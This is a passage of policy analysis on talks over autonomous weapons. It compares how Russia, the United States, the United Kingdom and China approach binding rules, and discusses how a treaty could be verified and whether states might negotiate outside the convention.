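Russia did the most to slow the conference. LB.ua, relaying The Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks and resisted stronger restrictions. Diplomats told the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient. Ukraine, which has as much reason as any country to want autonomous drones, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

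The United States also opposes binding rules, but it partly accepts the two-part approach. In 2023 it joined the United Kingdom and several other allies in proposing draft articles that would prohibit autonomous weapons incapable of complying with humanitarian law and regulate the others. Those articles mostly restated duties that states already have. The United States therefore objects less to the two categories than to new legal obligations.

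The United Kingdom has likewise preferred to apply existing law. Its armed forces' policy requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, while a broader Ministry of Defence document refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. American and British officers could agree with all of these phrases and still disagree about whether a drone may finish its search after losing contact.

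China's position sounds close to that of the states that want a treaty, but the ban it proposed would cover almost no realistic weapon. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as having several features together, including no human involvement throughout the whole process and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. With almost any realistic weapon, somebody chooses where to launch it, and a simple abort command would be enough to put it outside the ban. China could therefore support a treaty on those terms without giving up any system it is likely to build.

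A treaty would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a CCA's software allows it to select targets, and a government could change the setting in minutes. A treaty could require states to keep target-selection records and show them to investigators after a disputed attack, but governments would be reluctant to share records that reveal how their weapons work. A ban could still have value without inspections. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, but it gives military lawyers a clear rule to apply when a service proposes to buy such a laser.

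Some observers and former military officials have suggested that the states that want a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions this way, so no single state had a veto. Both treaties changed what many armed forces buy, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three, which have the largest programs, could still set a standard for other countries, including those that import drones. Negotiating inside the convention keeps all three in the talks but gives each of them a veto.
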